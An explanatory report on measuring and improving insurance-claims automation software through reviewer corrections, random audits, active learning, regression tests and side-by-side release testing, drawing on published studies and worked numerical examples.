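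Even expert reviewers disagree. If one adjuster pays the sudden part of a mixed loss and another refuses the whole claim, a model trained on both sets of decisions will tend to follow whichever adjuster handled more files. The insurer needs to settle what the policy means before it collects more examples.

Nobody knows the right answer for the 9,000 unreviewed claims. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the right answer (the label) exists only for cases that someone chose to check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data predicts something different from what its owners intended. If an insurer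 trains a model on inspected leaks, the model will estimate how likely a leak is to be gradual when an adjuster was suspicious enough to inspect it, rather than how likely any leak is to be gradual.

Treating unappealed denials as correct is especially misleading. About 96 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials are reversed on appeal. If a developer labels the other 904 as correct, but 40% of the 1,000 denials were wrong, 304 of those labels (34%) are false.

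Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the differences between decision-makers. Suppose one adjuster inspects half of her leak claims and another inspects a tenth, and the insurer assigns claims to them more or less at random. The first adjuster's files then give some idea of what the second missed. The method cannot help with claims that no adjuster would inspect. The 2018 paper suggests learning from the experts' judgement where they consistently agree. This seems risky in claims work, because colleagues who follow the same guidance can share its mistakes.

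The problem is worse when the reviewer knew something that isn't in the file, such as what the plumber told her on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data can then narrow a model's performance only to a range, and only for some ways of counting errors. An exact estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts account for which cases people checked and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked. An insurer can make both true for its automatic decisions by picking some of them at random for review.

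### Learning from past decisions

Insurers hold years of claims records, so their cheapest training data are their own past decisions. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a fairly small language model on millions of past warranty claims. The model reads a customer's complaint and its cause, and proposes a repair. In about 80% of test cases, its proposal was nearly identical to the repair on file. That is a good result if past practice was sound. But if adjusters used to replace whole air conditioners that needed only a new fuse, a model that did the same would score just as well.

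Copying past decisions does more harm when they are denials. Suppose an insurer's staff have often refused spinal imaging because they overlooked therapy notes in scanned files from small clinics. In the training data, requests with scanned files would then tend to end in refusal. A model could learn that pattern and refuse such requests even when the notes are easy to read. Its predictions would still look accurate when compared with other past decisions.

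Mello and colleagues note that some tools predict whether an appeal will succeed, and may base the prediction on the insurer's past behavior. An insurer that has rarely granted appeals would then get a low predicted chance of reversal, and so a reason to keep refusing. They also note that training data can lag behind changes in coverage policy, so a model may keep applying a rule that the insurer has dropped.

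Mello and colleagues warn that if staff cannot spot a tool's errors, the tool may get worse over time, because the underlying model learns from the outputs that users accept. They give no measurements, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose a tool makes 100 obvious errors a month, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 plausible ones, of which they catch 20. The developers retrain it on accepted outputs, and the obvious errors disappear while the plausible ones remain. Overrides fall from 110 a month to 20, which looks like a great success, but the errors that reviewers miss fall only from 90 to 80. If retraining also made the plausible errors a little more common, claimants could be worse off than before, even though overrides had fallen sharply.

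### Estimating the errors that nobody saw

In the month described above, reviewers overrode 15% of the claims they saw. That rate can't apply to the other 9,000 claims, because the insurer sent reviewers the claims that looked doubtful. To check the rest, the insurer picks 300 at random. A reviewer who decides each one without seeing the software's answer finds six errors.

Each audited claim represents 30 claims (9,000 / 300), so the six errors represent about 180. Adding the 150 that reviewers found gives about 330 errors in 10,000 claims, so the software's error rate before review was about 3.3%. Reviewers corrected the 150, so about 1.8% of claimants received a wrong decision that nobody had reviewed, and a few more received one that a reviewer had missed.

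The audit found only six errors, so its estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among the automatic decisions runs from 0.7 to 4.3%, or about 65 to 390 errors. The overall rate could therefore be between 2.2 and 5.4%. If the insurer repeated the audit for four months and found 24 errors in 1,200 claims, that range would narrow to 2.7 to 4.2%, provided that neither the software nor the mix of claims had changed. At $40 a claim, each month's audit costs $12,000.

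Weighting matters even more when the insurer samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose the 9,000 automatic decisions consist of 8,000 small claims and 1,000 large ones, and the insurer audits 150 of each. It finds one error among the small claims, which represents about 53 errors in that group, and five among the large ones, which represent about 33. The estimated total is about 87 errors. Pooling the two samples and multiplying the six errors by 30 would give 180. VA's inspectors had to weight their survivors' sample because they had deliberately drawn half of it from cases involving high blood pressure.

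All these figures assume that the reviewers are right. Suppose the auditor, too, catches 60% of errors and wrongly faults 1% of correct decisions. About three of her six errors would then be her own mistakes. The standard correction is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the audit, the formula gives (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or 1.7%, which is about 153 errors in the 9,000 claims. Applied to the 15% among reviewed claims, it gives 23.7%, the 237 real errors mentioned earlier. The overall total is then 390 errors, or 3.9%. The correction is reliable only if the insurer has good figures for the auditor's own accuracy, which it could get from planted errors.

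*Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions about hospital discharge summaries, makes a similar adjustment for the error rate of its automated marker. It also suggests that human markers need checking. Three medical students were 89%, 87% and 80% accurate against the study's reference answers, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.29). An auditor who wrongly faulted 11% of correct decisions would report about 33 errors in 300 claims that contained none. Having a second person check every error an auditor reports takes little work when there are only six, and it removes most false alarms. Finding the errors the auditor missed takes more work, because someone has to decide some of the other 294 claims again.

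### Asking people about the claims that teach most

An insurer that wants to improve its software, not just measure it, can do better than choosing claims for review at random. A model learns little from 500 ordinary burst-pipe claims after the first few dozen, but it might learn a lot from 20 claims that mix a sudden cause with a gradual one. Choosing the cases whose answers will improve a model most is called active learning. The most common method is to ask people to review the cases where the model's predictions are least certain.

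In *Data Mining to Predict and Prevent Errors in Health Insurance Claims Processing*, Kumar, Ghani and Mei (2010) described a system that predicted which health claims an insurer would have to reprocess because of payment errors. The system explained its predictions to the auditors who corrected the claims, and the researchers experimented with active learning to collect the auditors' feedback.

More recent results show that the choice of cases affects how many need review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to work out the sequence of treatments in patients' records, and had clinicians correct some of the results. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients when they took them in random order, and 62.2% when they started with those on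 whom the model reported the least confidence. With a score that gave lower confidence to patients with rare or disputed changes of treatment, they had to review 44.6%.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller advantage for asking experts about uncertain cases rather than random ones. The study tested a system for TikTok Pay that checks whether a new user is the same person as someone on a watchlist. Only 156 of 11,846 cases were true matches. With 1,000 questions to human experts, the version that asked about uncertain cases caught 136 true matches, compared with 134 for the version that asked about random cases, and raised about 220 fewer false alarms.

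Active learning still can't replace a random audit. It selects claims the model is unsure about, so it misses the confident errors, which do the most damage. The claims it selects are also unrepresentative by design, and the 15% override rate was unrepresentative too. Nor does active learning show when to stop reviewing. The researchers in the treatment study could tell when the remaining error had reached 5% because they had the right answers for the patients no clinician had reviewed. An insurer doesn't have those answers, and can only estimate the remaining error by checking some of the unreviewed claims at random. An insurer with capacity for 1,300 reviews a month could use 1,000 for doubtful claims and 300 for the audit, then add any confident errors the audit finds to the training examples.

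### What language models have gained from corrections

Since 2025 several companies have published systems in which a language model learns from experts' corrections, usually without retraining. In the TikTok Pay system, the model checks its reasoning about each case and refers points it is unsure of to an expert. It stores the answer with a date. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the system marks the old one as superseded or possibly outdated, and it can refer a conflict to the expert to settle. An insurer could handle changes in its hail cover the same way.

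GPT-4o, the underlying model, caught 110 of the 156 true matches without help and 139 after 1,000 questions. False alarms fell from about 4,050 to about 2,310. Even then, only about one in 18 of the people it flagged was a real match, so a person would still have to check every flag. These figures were calculated as if the experts were always right.

The same study supports asking reviewers for reasons as well as decisions. With 100 questions, the full system caught 130 matches. It caught 124 when the experts could give the right answer but no explanation, and 125 when the researchers turned off the handling of contradictions.

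The strongest results in work similar to claims review come from Shu and colleagues at BMO, whose system audits payslips, tax forms and other documents in mortgage applications. A language model split the bank's policy documents into separate procedures, which became the system's first instructions. Reviewers' notes and overrides become test cases, each with an expected result. Several copies of a model then look at different batches of failures and propose changes, and the system drops any proposal that too few of them support. A model rewrites the instructions, and the system tests the new version.

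On 210 cases that the system had not learned from, the pass rate rose from 23.3% with the original instructions to 80.0%. When experts edited the original instructions by hand, the pass rate was 60.0%. The largest gain, from 4.3% to 91.4%, was on cases where the model had given answers that the documents didn't support. The pass rate reached only 62.9% on unusual cases that the policy didn't explicitly cover.

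Two features of the test make these numbers look better than they would in practice. A case counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds, whereas a live system would normally get only one. The researchers also gave equal weight to routine cases, unsupported answers and unusual cases, so the starting rate was much lower than the bank would see in ordinary work. The comparison with hand editing is still fair, because the researchers used the same test for both methods.

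At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues used corrections from more than 5,000 support cases to retrain their models. The share of relevant documents that the software found rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and the share of correct replies rose from 85.1% to 88.2%. Updates took weeks instead of three months. Before retraining the part of the software that finds documents, the team used a language model to remove 14.3% of the examples as doubtful. Without that filter, the software found only 67.0% of the relevant documents.

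They also found that training the model on the replies staff preferred made it more helpful by the company's measure but made its citations of source documents less accurate. When they trained it only on the preferred replies that staff had used, its citations improved again and helpfulness stayed above its starting level. A claims model trained on the letters that reviewers prefer might likewise write more pleasing letters that cite the wrong clause.

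A correction may also need enforcement. *TellOnce* (2026) tested how well AI coding assistants followed preferences that users had already expressed. Assistants with no record of the earlier corrections satisfied 31.6% of them. This rose to 54.0% when the relevant corrections were written out as rules, and to 70.1% when the system turned them into checks that ran during the work. Some assistants repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. This suggests that a claims department should put a correction such as "never refuse without citing a clause" both in the prompt and in ordinary code that blocks any letter that breaks the rule.

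### Testing a change before release

Fixing one error can break something that used to work. Shu and colleagues ran their system through four rounds of updates, each based on 15 days of feedback from the bank, and compared it with a version that did not keep the cases it had already solved. By the fourth round, the pass rate on past problems had fallen from 85.7% to 70% in the version without those cases, but stayed near 84% in the system that kept them. An insurer should therefore keep every confirmed error as a permanent test, with the original documents and the right answer, and run all the tests before each release.

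The test set needs ordinary claims too, or a new version could pass by paying everything that the old one wrongly refused. Files in *InsClaimBench* come in families of about ten that differ only in particular facts. An insurer could do the same by storing the kitchen claim alongside a version with no split line, which it should refuse, and a version with no rot, where it owes $2,600 more. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which tests AI agents on filling in prior authorization requests for genetic sequencing, addresses a related problem by giving equal weight to valid requests and to deficient ones that the agent should hold back. If 80% of requests were valid, an agent that filled in every form perfectly but never held one back would score 50% under this weighting, compared with 80% without it.

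The answers in a test set can also be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an automated auditor over 1,047 questions from a widely used test of medical calculations. At least four of the five flagged the official answer as suspicious for 279 questions (26.6%). Two people should therefore agree on an answer before it enters the set, and someone should recheck any test that a good new version of the system keeps failing.

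A new version of a system can score well overall but handle one type of claim worse than before. The BMO system rejects a new version if the pass rate in any category falls more than 5% below its starting level. In one run it rejected four of nine candidates for this reason, although their overall results were competitive with those of the versions it had kept. An insurer could set similar limits for hail, burst pipe and theft claims, and a stricter one for refusals.

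Corrections that become fixed rules need a check for side effects. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system for processing invoices in which an expert explains an error in plain language and a model drafts a rule. In the kitchen case, the rule might send a claim to an adjuster whenever the invoice mentions a split line and the software proposes to refuse. The system checks that the rule catches the original case, then tries it on a sample of past cases. If it catches others by mistake, the model narrows it, up to three times. An expert must approve the rule before it takes effect, and the system saves a copy of the old rules so that anyone can undo the change. The paper reports no measured gain in accuracy. The sample can also miss rare errors, since a rule that wrongly affects one claim in 500 would go unnoticed in a sample of 100 about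 82% of the time.

They recommend a second approval in some cases, partly to prevent anyone from adding a malicious rule unnoticed. This is particularly important in claims departments, where a manager under pressure to cut costs could propose a "correction" that only makes the system refuse more claims.

The last test before release is to run the new version beside the old one on live claims, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Reviewers need to check only the claims on which the two disagree, since errors they share don't affect the comparison. Suppose the versions disagree on 200 of a month's 10,000 claims, and reviewers find the new version right on 130, the old one on 60, and neither on ten. The new version would make 70 fewer errors a month, and reviewing the 200 claims would cost $8,000 at $40 each. If 45 of the 60 claims that only the old version got right were hail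 claims, the insurer could release the new version for all other claims.

### Watching the new version

After release, a cloud provider can update a model and silently change how it responds to every prompt in an application, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*. They recommend keeping a version history of prompts, as programmers do with code, and running tests continuously instead of only at release. If a claims department runs a fixed test set every night and the score drops when the department hasn't changed anything, the provider has probably updated the model.

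Claims also change over time, and a fixed test set cannot detect this because its claims stay the same. The random audit can detect it, but slowly. Quicker signs include a jump in the share of claims refused or sent to reviewers, or a new reason code that suddenly becomes common. When the software needs retraining, the training data should still include old examples. Zhao and colleagues found that training on old and new corrections together improved the ranking of documents by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new corrections alone.

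A change log should list, for each release, the corrections that prompted it, the new wording or rule, the test results, and who approved it. If refusals rise in March, an analyst can see what changed in February and reverse it. The log would also help an insurer find and reopen claims that an earlier version got wrong.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop for an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 Nvidia employees. The team released changes in stages and had to cope with how little feedback users gave. Claims reviewers have even less reason to write careful explanations if nothing seems to come of them. They should hear whether each correction led to a new prompt or a second reader disagreed with it. Hearing about disagreements matters at least as much as hearing about changes. Some staff at VA's regional offices told inspectors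 that, because nobody gave them feedback, they believed they were overriding the software correctly. None of these studies measured whether telling reviewers what their corrections changed improves their later corrections.

### Results from insurers and agencies

No insurer or benefits agency seems to have published how much its decisions improved because the software learned from reviewers' corrections. The closest result is from a lecture on the 2010 health claims system. Using data from a large US insurer, Kumar (2010) reported that the system found claims with payment errors about ten times as precisely as existing methods. That compares the system with older ways of picking claims, so it doesn't isolate what the auditors' feedback added. The warranty model's 80% measures agreement with past handling, so it doesn't show this improvement either.

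VA has more logged corrections to learn from than most organisations. Its commitments to the inspectors cover the accuracy of raters' overrides, but do not include measuring whether those overrides lead to improvements in the rating software.

The gains at BMO, TikTok Pay and Airbnb make it plausible that claims software would improve too, but how much is uncertain. Newer models would probably start out more accurate than the ones in those studies, leaving less to correct. Correct answers may also be harder to establish in claims, because two adjusters may never agree on when a leak began, whereas a bank's experts can usually settle what a payslip says. An insurer that runs new versions beside old ones would already have most of the data for a first published estimate. The estimate would need only the number of claims on which the versions disagreed and how often reviewers found each version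 right.
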